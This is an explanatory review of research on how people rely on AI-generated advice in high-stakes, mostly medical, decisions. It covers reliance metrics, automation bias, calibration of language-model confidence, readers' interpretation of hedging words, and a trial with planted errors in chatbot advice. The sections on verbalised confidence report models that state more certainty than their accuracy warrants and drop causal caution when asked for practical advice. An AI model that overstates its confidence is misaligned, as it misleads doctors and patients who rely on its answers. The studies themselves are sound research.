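# How people respond to uncertainty from AI-generated text in high-stakes decisions

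## Reliance, uncertainty and how experiments measure them

People increasingly put medical, legal and financial questions to large language models such as ChatGPT, which are trained on huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. The answer may be wrong, and its wording may convey too much or too little confidence. Psychologists, computer scientists and medical researchers study whether people then follow the answer, check it, ignore it or admit that they do not know. Much of their attention goes to medicine because mistakes there can do serious harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year.

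Suppose a doctor's patient has a swollen, sore calf after a long flight. The doctor suspects a clot in a deep vein, which can travel to the lungs and kill. Before ordering an ultrasound scan, she types her findings into a chatbot. It replies that a muscle strain is the most likely cause and that a scan is "probably not urgent". She has to decide whether to scan today.

She is unsure about three things. The first is whether the patient has a clot. She was unsure of this before she opened the chatbot, and the scan is the way to reduce that uncertainty. The second is whether the text is right, because even if most patients like this one have a strain, the model's answer may be wrong for this patient. The third is what the wording means. "Probably not urgent" could mean that nine in ten such patients can safely wait, or six in ten, or it could be a stock phrase that turns up in any medical answer.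 Two doctors could agree about the patient and about the program's track record and still interpret that phrase differently.

The caution in a model's wording can also change with the prompt while the evidence stays the same. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading models six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but could not establish a cause. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal conclusion in 91.7% to 100% of trials. When it asked for practical recommendations on the same data, they did so in 6.7% to 18.3%. A short request to reconsider the causal claim restored the caution in at least 71.4% of cases. This is a single-author working paper about firms adopting AI, so we can infer little from its percentages about medical decisions such as those involving blood clots. Still, a manager who read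 only the recommendations would usually not have learned that the data could not establish a cause.

Decision theorists also distinguish risk, where a person knows the odds, from ambiguity, where she does not. Someone betting on red faces risk if the urn holds fifty red balls and fifty black, and ambiguity if it holds a hundred red and black balls in an undisclosed mix. A doctor who uses a blood test with a well-measured miss rate is dealing with risk. If she uses a chatbot and nobody has measured how often it errs on patients like hers, she is dealing with ambiguity, and its score on an exam-style test of medical questions gives her only partial information about that error rate. A stated "80% sure" helps only if about 80% of such answers turn out to be right, a match that researchers call calibration. Ambiguous wording is a separate problem that a writer can fix quickly by rephrasing, whereas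 learning unknown odds requires collecting data.

### Trust and reliance

Reliance means letting the AI's output determine one's decision. It is a behavior that an observer can record, whereas trust is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use a definition from earlier research on automation, in which trust is the attitude that somebody or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person could be harmed. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust more briefly as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

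The doctor's trust in the chatbot can differ from her reliance on it. She may distrust the chatbot but still follow its advice to skip the scan, because the scanner has no free slot and the text gives her a reason. Or she may generally trust it but overrule it today because she has seen a calf like this before.

In practice, trust and reliance are moderately correlated. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated with following the AI's recommendation at r = 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and likewise warn that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. A survey in which doctors say they distrust chatbots is therefore weak evidence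 about what they do with a chatbot's answer at work.

Whether reliance is good or bad depends on whether the AI is right. Over-reliance means following AI output when it is wrong. For example, the doctor over-relies if she sends the patient home because of the text and the patient does have a clot. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring AI output when it is right and one's own answer is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and one's own answer is wrong, and keeping one's own answer when it is right and the AI is wrong.

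These definitions are slightly unfair to the doctor because they rely on knowledge she lacked. She can follow the text for good reasons and still be counted as over-relying because this patient was the exception. Schemmer and colleagues partly address this by separating random AI errors from systematic ones. If the errors are random, with no pattern a person could spot, she should always follow the AI if it is better than she is on average, and never if it is worse. Judging each answer on its merits helps only when the errors are systematic, for instance if a model regularly underestimates the risk of clots in young patients and a doctor can learn to notice it.

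### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments on this question use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant, or "judge", reads a case and gives an initial answer, then sees the advice and gives a final answer, which may be the same. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can score both responses. They also choose the cases, which lets them control how often the advice is wrong.

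Without the first answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a doctor who ends up agreeing with the AI followed it or thought the same all along. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. It is somewhat unrealistic, because many people read a chatbot's text before they have formed any view. Writing down an answer first may also make people more inclined to defend it.

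Records of ordinary chatbot use don't include the user's answer before seeing the AI's, or the correct answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, had a language model classify users' replies in 489,283 real exchanges. When responding to a checkable claim or recommendation, users asked for support for it or disputed it 28.7% of the time. Some of the users who did neither may have checked elsewhere, and some may have had no need to. Researchers can't tell from the logs, which is a major reason to run experiments.

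If the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose the doctor first puts the chance of a clot at 40%, the chatbot's text gives 10%, and she settles on 25%. The weight is (25 − 40) / (10 − 40) = 0.5, so she moved halfway toward the chatbot's estimate. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so the case is excluded.

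People mostly move less than halfway from their own estimate towards an advisor's. Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants moved 32% of the way when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality. The main literature search dates from February 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so these figures are a baseline for advice in general rather than for AI text. Psychologists tend to think people move too little, because when two people are equally accurate and err independently, the average of their estimates is usually more accurate than either one. Moving more than halfway is best when the advisor is more accurate than the person being advised, and moving less is best when the advisor is less accurate.

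An average also hides what individuals do. Løhre and Halkjelsvik (2024), in *Advice taking when the stakes are high*, point out that weights often cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1. Many people keep their own estimate, adopt the advice or average the two, and few move exactly 39% of the way from their own estimate to the advice.

### Scoring whether people follow the right advice

Weight of advice measures influence regardless of whether the advice is correct, so a doctor who moves all the way to the advised figure scores 1 even if that figure is wrong. It also works only for numerical answers, whereas the choice in the opening case is whether to scan. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two scores for answers that are either right or wrong.

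- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the correct answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

An invented example with 100 cases shows how they work.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | What the person does | Correct at the end |
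|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Stays wrong | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. Relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. Final accuracy is 79%. The person alone would have scored 70%, and the AI alone 80%. With ideal reliance, she would make every good switch, refuse every bad one, and score 90%.

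The AI raised her accuracy by nine points, to 79%, but she would have done slightly better by copying it every time. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance "appropriate" only when the person with AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, so she falls just short of their standard. If she had kept her own answer in six of the ten cases where only she was right, she would have reached 81% and met it.

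In this example, final accuracy is 60 + 20 × (relative AI reliance) + 10 × (relative self-reliance). Someone who copies the AI blindly scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and gets 80%. Someone who always ignores the AI scores 0 and 1, and gets 70%. Researchers need to report both scores because each of these people has a perfect score on one of them. The multipliers, 20 and 10, depend on the mix of cases, not the person. With a weaker AI, the self-reliance multiplier could easily be the larger one, and the person who ignores the AI would then be more accurate.

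The sum also gives every mistake the same weight. A missed clot and an unnecessary scan each count for one point, though doctors wouldn't consider them equally serious.

The 0.40 matches the result of one experiment but not another. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of the trials without an explanation and 37.7% of those with one, a difference well within chance. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to sort 16 hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants who saw advice without an explanation kept 71.87% of their correct answers when the advice was wrong, but switched to correct advice in only 29.59% of the cases where their own answer was wrong, so they relied on it too little. Their average accuracy fell from 55.50% to 53.94% after the advice, so by the study's own criterion their reliance was not appropriate. Evidently,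 how readily people defer to a machine is not fixed and depends heavily on the task.

The hotel experiment showed participants more AI errors than they would normally see, which is common in this literature. The AI was 86% accurate in general, so a participant would have seen about two wrong answers in 16, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Otherwise they would have had too few errors to study. To estimate the share of decisions that would go wrong in practice, one has to multiply the share of wrong advice that people followed in the experiment by how often the AI errs in real use, and for many uses nobody knows that figure.

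Percentages from different papers may not be comparable either. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten that use an older one, which considers only the advice and the final answer. In the 100 cases, the AI is wrong 20 times and the person ends up wrong in 16 of those, so the older approach gives an over-reliance rate of 80%. Schemmer and colleagues' approach gives 60% for the same decisions, because it counts six bad switches out of ten. The remaining two studies use a third scheme, which would label the 15 good switches "beneficial over-reliance", a term most other researchers would consider contradictory.

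The gap between 60% and 80% comes from the ten cases in which both are wrong. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. That is reasonable for measurement, but these may be the worst cases for a patient, because the text confirms the doctor's mistake and removes a reason to look again. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier research which found that people can become less critical of an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion.

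### Where automation bias comes from

Worry about people deferring to machines is much older than chatbots. It grew out of aviation and process control, where pilots and plant operators supervise systems that run mostly by themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequate checking. Parasuraman and Riley described both "misuse" of automation, meaning over-reliance on it, and "disuse", meaning neglect of it.

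Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and divided people's mistakes into errors of omission and errors of commission. A pilot makes an error of omission when he misses a fault because no alarm went off, and an error of commission when he follows a wrong instruction from the system. Similarly, a doctor makes an error of omission if she never considers a clot because the chatbot left it off its list of possible causes, and an error of commission if she treats a strain because the list wrongly included one. Most experiments with AI advice test for commission, because the advice in them always recommends something.

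Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both automation bias and complacency, the related failure to monitor a system. Complacency appeared when several tasks competed for people's attention, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. That last claim is strong, and it rests on studies of older machines that produced much less language. But it is consistent with a more recent trial in Sánchez's review, in which wrong model advice still misled physicians trained in AI.

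An alarm is only on or off, whereas a language model can give fluent reasons for its advice on almost any subject. Okumura suggests that this makes the advice more credible while leaving non-experts few ways to test it. That is plausible, though his experiment tested models rather than readers.

Automation bias and over-reliance are easy to confuse. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, is one possible cause. A doctor who checks the text against a textbook, finds no error and makes a mistake by following it has over-relied on the AI without skipping any checks.

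### What stands in for high stakes

Ethics committees would not let researchers give doctors wrong advice about real patients to test whether they notice it, so researchers use substitutes. The most common substitute in medical studies is the vignette, a written case, real or invented, that participants make decisions about. Sánchez found only one randomised trial that compared doctors' open-ended diagnosis with and without a language model, and it used vignettes.

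Experiments also use small payments as a substitute for real stakes. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 for taking part and 12 cents for each correct decision, so a participant could earn at most €1.92 for being right across 16 reviews. In an older study that Løhre and Halkjelsvik describe as typical of advice research, students guessed the dates of historical events for a bonus of at most about $4.50. Payments like these give people a reason to pay attention but don't make them afraid of being wrong.

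Researchers can also recruit professionals, who bring their training and habits even if nobody's health is at risk, but few do. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or online crowd workers, and about seven had no working AI, only prepared answers that participants believed came from one. Studies with professionals can give different results. Løhre and Halkjelsvik cite an experiment in which general practitioners estimated the chance of cancer in realistic but hypothetical patients and then saw an algorithm's estimate. The doctors' weight of advice averaged 0.54, well above the usual 0.39. It is hard to say whether that reflects the gravity of cancer or the doctors' respect for a validated algorithm.

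Løhre and Halkjelsvik studied decisions with real money at stake on a Norwegian television game show. Contestants estimated odd quantities, such as how far a cow walks in a day, and could win up to 100,000 kroner, about $10,000. At three points they could ask family, celebrities or the viewers in their home town for an estimate and then revise their own. Over 147 such decisions the average weight of advice was 0.58, though the advice barely improved their estimates. This doesn't establish that high stakes make people rely more on advice, because the contestants asked for it, whereas most laboratory participants receive it without asking. Contestants also tended to save the advice for questions worth more money, and they were answering hard questions on national television. The advisors were also people rather than AI systems.

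Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting more caution, in which people over-relied less when a correct answer was worth more to them. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since someone can give advice more weight overall and still be choosier about which advice to take. But together they don't settle whether higher stakes make people rely on advice more or less. A doctor making a high-stakes decision might check the advice more carefully, or she might welcome a second opinion to point to if things go wrong.

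Large trials with real patients exist for AI that reads medical images. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes at length, randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. It measured how many cancers the screening found and missed, but it involved no chatbot text and was not designed to detect when radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Vignette experiments can detect this, but they leave out most of what surrounds a decision in a clinic, such as colleagues to consult, the fear of a lawsuit, and patients whose return visits show whether the doctor was right. Most importantly, a doctor in a vignette usually has to choose between her own answer and the machine's using only the information provided, whereas a doctor seeing a patient with a swollen calf can order a scan.

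## How language models express uncertainty and what readers understand

A language model gives two different signals of its confidence, and people who use a chatbot normally see only one of them. When a doctor's chatbot replies that a scan is "probably not urgent", the phrase may not show how sure the model is, even though it appears to.

### Token probabilities and verbalised confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, first computing a probability for every token it could write next. For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D just before the model writes its answer. If C is the most likely letter at 46%, the model's internal confidence in that answer is 46%. For an open question, the researcher can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of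 "true".

Verbalised confidence is the confidence a model states in its text, such as "I'm fairly sure", or "85%" if the prompt asks for a number. The model generates these words as it does the rest of its text, as a likely continuation of what came before, so they need not match the probabilities it assigned to the answer.

Training can widen the mismatch. Developers usually have people compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect of this training on nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers included words expressing certainty or doubt. When the prompt asked for such words, most of the models expressed certainty more often than they hedged. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared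 with 68% of the hedged answers, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy.

Before training on human preferences, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 hedged more often than they expressed certainty. After that training, they expressed certainty more often than they hedged. In the preference data, people had chosen hedged texts slightly less often than plain ones. A program trained on such choices to score answers gave plain statements an average of 4.03 and hedged ones −1.86. Those models are now obsolete, so the 5% and 47% figures describe only past systems. But training could still discourage hedging wherever raters mark answers down for admitting doubt.

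Readers can take an answer with no hedge as a confident one. In a test by Zhou and colleagues with only 25 people, participants were about as willing to rely on a plain "It's..." as on an explicit statement of certainty.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest another possible cause of overconfident text. Once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it, so the explanation may sound more certain than the model's internal probability for that answer justifies. They did not test this conjecture.

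A model's internal probabilities can reflect how a term is spelled as well as how likely a claim is to be right, so they are not a "true" confidence that the model's words distort. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. The model wrote the name as five tokens, "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". It gave the first a low probability, but the rest were almost inevitable after "Ant", so most of the average of 0.754 over all five reflects the term's spelling.

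Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, but consistent answers aren't always well supported by the evidence. For example, if a patient reports only a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training text, even though a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

### Calibration and discrimination

To see how researchers score calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, suppose a model answers 100 medical questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 42 right, which is 70%. On the other 40 it states 60% and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

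expected calibration error = 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12

Zero is perfect. The measure ignores direction, so 0.12 could equally come from a model that is too cautious.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, suppose a model states 90% and 70% confidence in two right answers, and 80% and 60% in two wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the score is 0.75. Researchers call this score the AUC, for "area under the curve". A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

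A model can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. If it states 70% every time and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its discrimination is 0.5 and the doctor learns nothing about which patients to check again. If it states 99% whenever it is right and 95% whenever it is wrong, its discrimination is perfect but its calibration is poor. A reader who knew this pattern could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but a first-time reader would see only high confidence in every answer. Developers can often fix poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling can't fix poor discrimination because it doesn't add the missing information.

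### Overconfidence in medical tasks

Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found them overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a concern for medicine because doctors have most reason to ask for help with hard cases.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, August 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The models had to choose an option and state their confidence. The researchers then replaced the correct option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer".

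| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Stated confidence, original questions | Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | Stated confidence after the removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% |

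On the original questions, GPT-5 was slightly underconfident and the other four models were overconfident, Mistral-7B extremely so. After the removal, GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" only half as often as GPT-4o, but it expressed less confidence in the answers it gave instead. It was wrong with more than 80% confidence on 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Ranking the two models by either figure alone would therefore be misleading.

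The study's title refers to missing clinical information, but this test removed the correct answer option and left the case description unchanged. Strictly speaking, the right reply was "none of these", which the models could not choose. A model that worked out the correct diagnosis and then picked the closest remaining option would count as a failure. In a separate test, the researchers added warnings to the original questions, such as that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy hardly changed and confidence fell only slightly, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard as a failure to respond to uncertainty. But no details had been removed, so a model was arguably right to ignore the warning.

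They also compared stated confidence with token probabilities after the removal. Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, but its token probability was 28%, slightly above the 25% expected if four options were equally likely. For GPT-4o the two figures were close, at 86% and 88%, but it chose the only acceptable option 38% of the time. Agreement between the two measures therefore doesn't guarantee that either is right. The researchers could not make the comparison for GPT-5 because OpenAI's interface did not supply its token probabilities.

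In a January 2026 benchmark, Ren and colleagues withheld information about the patient while GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 diagnosed 583 cases without answer options. The models first saw a single sentence or exchange, then 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and all of the case. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more information. The researchers compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, and one of the simplest, asking the model for a number from 0 to 100, seemed to do very well. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 with its accuracy in all three sets of cases.

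That correlation is limited evidence because it is calculated from only six averages, one for each amount of information. If a model's confidence rose steadily from 90% to 95% over the six steps while its accuracy rose steadily from 10% to 60%, the correlation would be perfect, but the model would still be far too confident. It is useful to know that stated confidence rises when the model has more information, but the result doesn't show that the model is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

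Discrimination also varied a lot with the type of case. One method measures how widely the model's token probabilities are spread. With Llama-3.1, it scored 0.766 on cases from medical licensing exams but 0.501, about the level of chance, on a set of synthetic patients. A hospital that tested such a method on exam questions would learn little about how it performs on the hospital's own patients.

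Ren and colleagues argue that confidence in a diagnosis should also depend on whether the patient has supplied enough information. Their method has the model look up the typical symptoms of its proposed diagnosis and mark whether the patient's account supports, omits or contradicts each one. In their example, a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever gets a diagnosis of appendicitis with a confidence of only 30 out of 100, because decisive symptoms are missing. On the synthetic patients with Llama-3.1, the method's discrimination was 0.129 higher than the average of the 27 other methods. However, an average is easier to beat than the best of those methods, and the researchers who built this method also built the benchmark.

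The worst result comes from a workshop paper, *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, June 2026). It tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, on tables of data from 300 hospital patients. The model had to predict whether each patient had acute kidney injury and state its confidence. With no worked examples in the prompt, it was right 49% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.856, and missed every patient who had the condition. When the researchers added four solved examples and a list of the most informative features for each patient, accuracy rose to 75.3% and confidence to 0.939.

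Confidence depended on whether the prompt contained solved examples, not on accuracy. Adding only the examples gave 68.3% accuracy and a confidence of 0.937. Adding the list of features as well raised accuracy by seven points but left confidence unchanged. Confidence also didn't help identify wrong predictions, since its discrimination was 0.50 without the examples and 0.533 with them.

Dasula and colleagues then trained a separate program to estimate when Qwen would be right, mainly from how far its stated reasons differed from those of a conventional statistical model. This cut the calibration error from 0.254 to 0.080 and raised discrimination to 0.71. The program could therefore partly predict errors that were not apparent from Qwen's own confidence.

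This result comes from one small model on one task, and GPT-5's results above suggest that at least some larger models behave differently. None of the models in these three medical studies is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the studies' exact percentages will soon be outdated.

### What readers infer from an answer

Even a well-calibrated model helps readers only if they can tell how confident it is. In a 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can judge this from a model's explanations. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini for short-answer trivia questions. For each question, they recorded the model's internal confidence from its token probabilities and had the model explain its answer in writing. People recruited online in the United States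 then saw the question and the explanation, but not the internal confidence, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The two main experiments had 301 participants, who each judged 40 questions.

The researchers had two sets of probabilities for the same answers, one from the model and one from its readers, and compared both with whether the answers were correct. They call the difference in calibration between the two sets the calibration gap, and the difference in discrimination the discrimination gap.

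| Model | Whose confidence | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model's, internal | 0.104 | 0.751 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 |
| | Readers', matched phrases | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | The model's, internal | 0.154 | 0.746 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.291 | 0.602 |
| | Readers', matched phrases | 0.225 | 0.652 |
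| GPT-4o mini | The model's, internal | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| | Readers', matched phrases | 0.111 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' internal probabilities were much better. Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The calibration gap was large for the multiple-choice questions and small for the trivia.

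The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, which may explain part of the overestimate. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of a larger pool of trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain all of it. PaLM 2 was about as accurate on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and its readers had the largest calibration error. An unusually hard set of questions also wouldn't explain why readers were so poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones within it.

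In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write each explanation as if they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length, using a long explanation, a short one or a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers' confidence in the answers rose with each step in the model's stated confidence. Across the three models, it was also higher for long explanations than for short ones. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115 and 34 words. The extra length did not help readers judge the answers. Discrimination was about the same for the long explanations (0.54) and the bare statements (0.57). Chatbots tend to write at length, so some of the confidence people place in them may come from the length of their answers.

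Finally, the researchers asked what would happen if the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they used "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" for confidence above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" for anything higher. As the table shows, both gaps narrowed for all three models. For GPT-4o mini, readers had a lower calibration error than the model.

The researchers got this result by reusing ratings from the second experiment, so no participant used a system that worked this way. The phrases in that experiment were unrelated to the model's confidence, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data, which makes the result look better. But the improvement does not depend on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error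 was 0.203 and discrimination was 0.649, both still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and more natural wording gave similar results.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also introduce errors into its answer. GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity" when asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. When later told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

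Matching the phrases to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates of whether the model was right, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's, and in 82% of cases they chose the same one. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A doctor often has a way to find a better answer, so a reliable signal of doubt could help her much more than it helped these participants.

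### Why the same phrase means different things

The phrases in that experiment came in three clearly ordered levels. Ordinary medical prose is less orderly, and readers disagree about what its words mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thinks it is. As a group, they put the 14 phrases in a consistent order, but individuals gave widely different probabilities for the same phrase.

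"Possible" is the best-documented example of an uncertainty word that readers interpret differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compares language models with an older synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz, who pooled 20 studies of how people translate such words into numbers. The average for "possible" was about 37%, but few readers chose a number close to that. One group put the word near zero and another near 50%. Presumably the first group took it to mean "it can't be ruled out" and the second "it could go either way". If the chatbot tells the doctor that a clot is "possible", the doctor may read that as a chance near zero or near 50%.

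In the pooled human data, the numbers people gave for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than the 100 expected of opposites, and those for "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84. "A strain is likely" and "a clot is unlikely" may therefore leave readers with different impressions even when those are the only two possible diagnoses. Petridis and colleagues also cite research in which people translated negative wording into numbers less precisely.

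The number a reader assigns to an uncertainty phrase can also depend on what the reader already believes, how serious the event is and how common it is. Belem and colleagues avoided most of these effects by using statements about strangers that nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets. A doctor reading about her own patient is not neutral in this way, so doctors could well disagree more about what a phrase means than the participants in these experiments did.

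Language models and their readers assign somewhat different probabilities to the same words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but they gave "possible" about 51% on average, and most of them rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people do. If a model chooses its words by the same scale, its "unlikely" corresponds to a higher probability than the average reader infers, so a reader told that a blood clot is "unlikely" could underestimate the risk. The test used single words without context, so it doesn't establish that models write medical answers this way.

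Belem and colleagues found that models gave the same uncertainty phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a true statement than a false one, and that people did this much less. In June 2024, the researchers also had ChatGPT write headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought something "probable". ChatGPT used "conclude" for the claim that humans are the main driver of climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" for the claim that early vaccination increases the chance of autism. Most people would welcome the weaker wording about vaccination, but a model summarising a specialist's letter could change a "probable" in the same way, and a doctor who read only the summary would not know which word the specialist had used.

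## How often people follow wrong AI text

Readers who misjudge a model's confidence may still reject its wrong answers. To measure how often people reject wrong answers, researchers plant errors in AI text and look at what people decide after reading it.

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later appeared in *NEJM AI*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included training in how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual reference sources. Half the doctors received recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations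 for three of the six cases. Opening the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

Three physicians graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The researchers also scored the diagnosis each doctor put first.

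| Measure | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw difference is one group's score minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that tries to account for differences between the doctors in the two groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, chance can easily put more of the stronger ones in one group. If the doctors who received the errors would have scored two points higher than the others on the same advice, a raw gap of 12 points would mean that the errors lowered their scores by 14. In this trial the adjustment widened the gap on both measures, which suggests that the doctors who received errors were slightly stronger to begin with.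 The raw and adjusted results don't contradict each other, since the 95% confidence interval for the adjusted difference of 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) includes the raw difference.

Both scores average over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the clean cases, the whole loss came from the three with errors, where the raw loss was about 29 points. The doctors would then have put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors. So they probably got most of these cases right despite the wrong text, though some doctors never opened it.

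### What doctors would have done without the advice

This trial shows that doctors do worse with partly wrong AI advice than with correct advice, but it can't show whether they would have done better with no advice, because both groups used AI. If the same doctors would have scored 70% alone, even the flawed advice raised their scores by about three points. If they would have scored 85% alone, the correct advice added nothing and the errors lowered their scores by about 12 points.

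Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial, arguing that wrong information from any source misleads doctors. A confident colleague or a misprinted textbook might have misled the doctors in the trial just as badly, in which case "automation bias" would be the wrong name for the effect.

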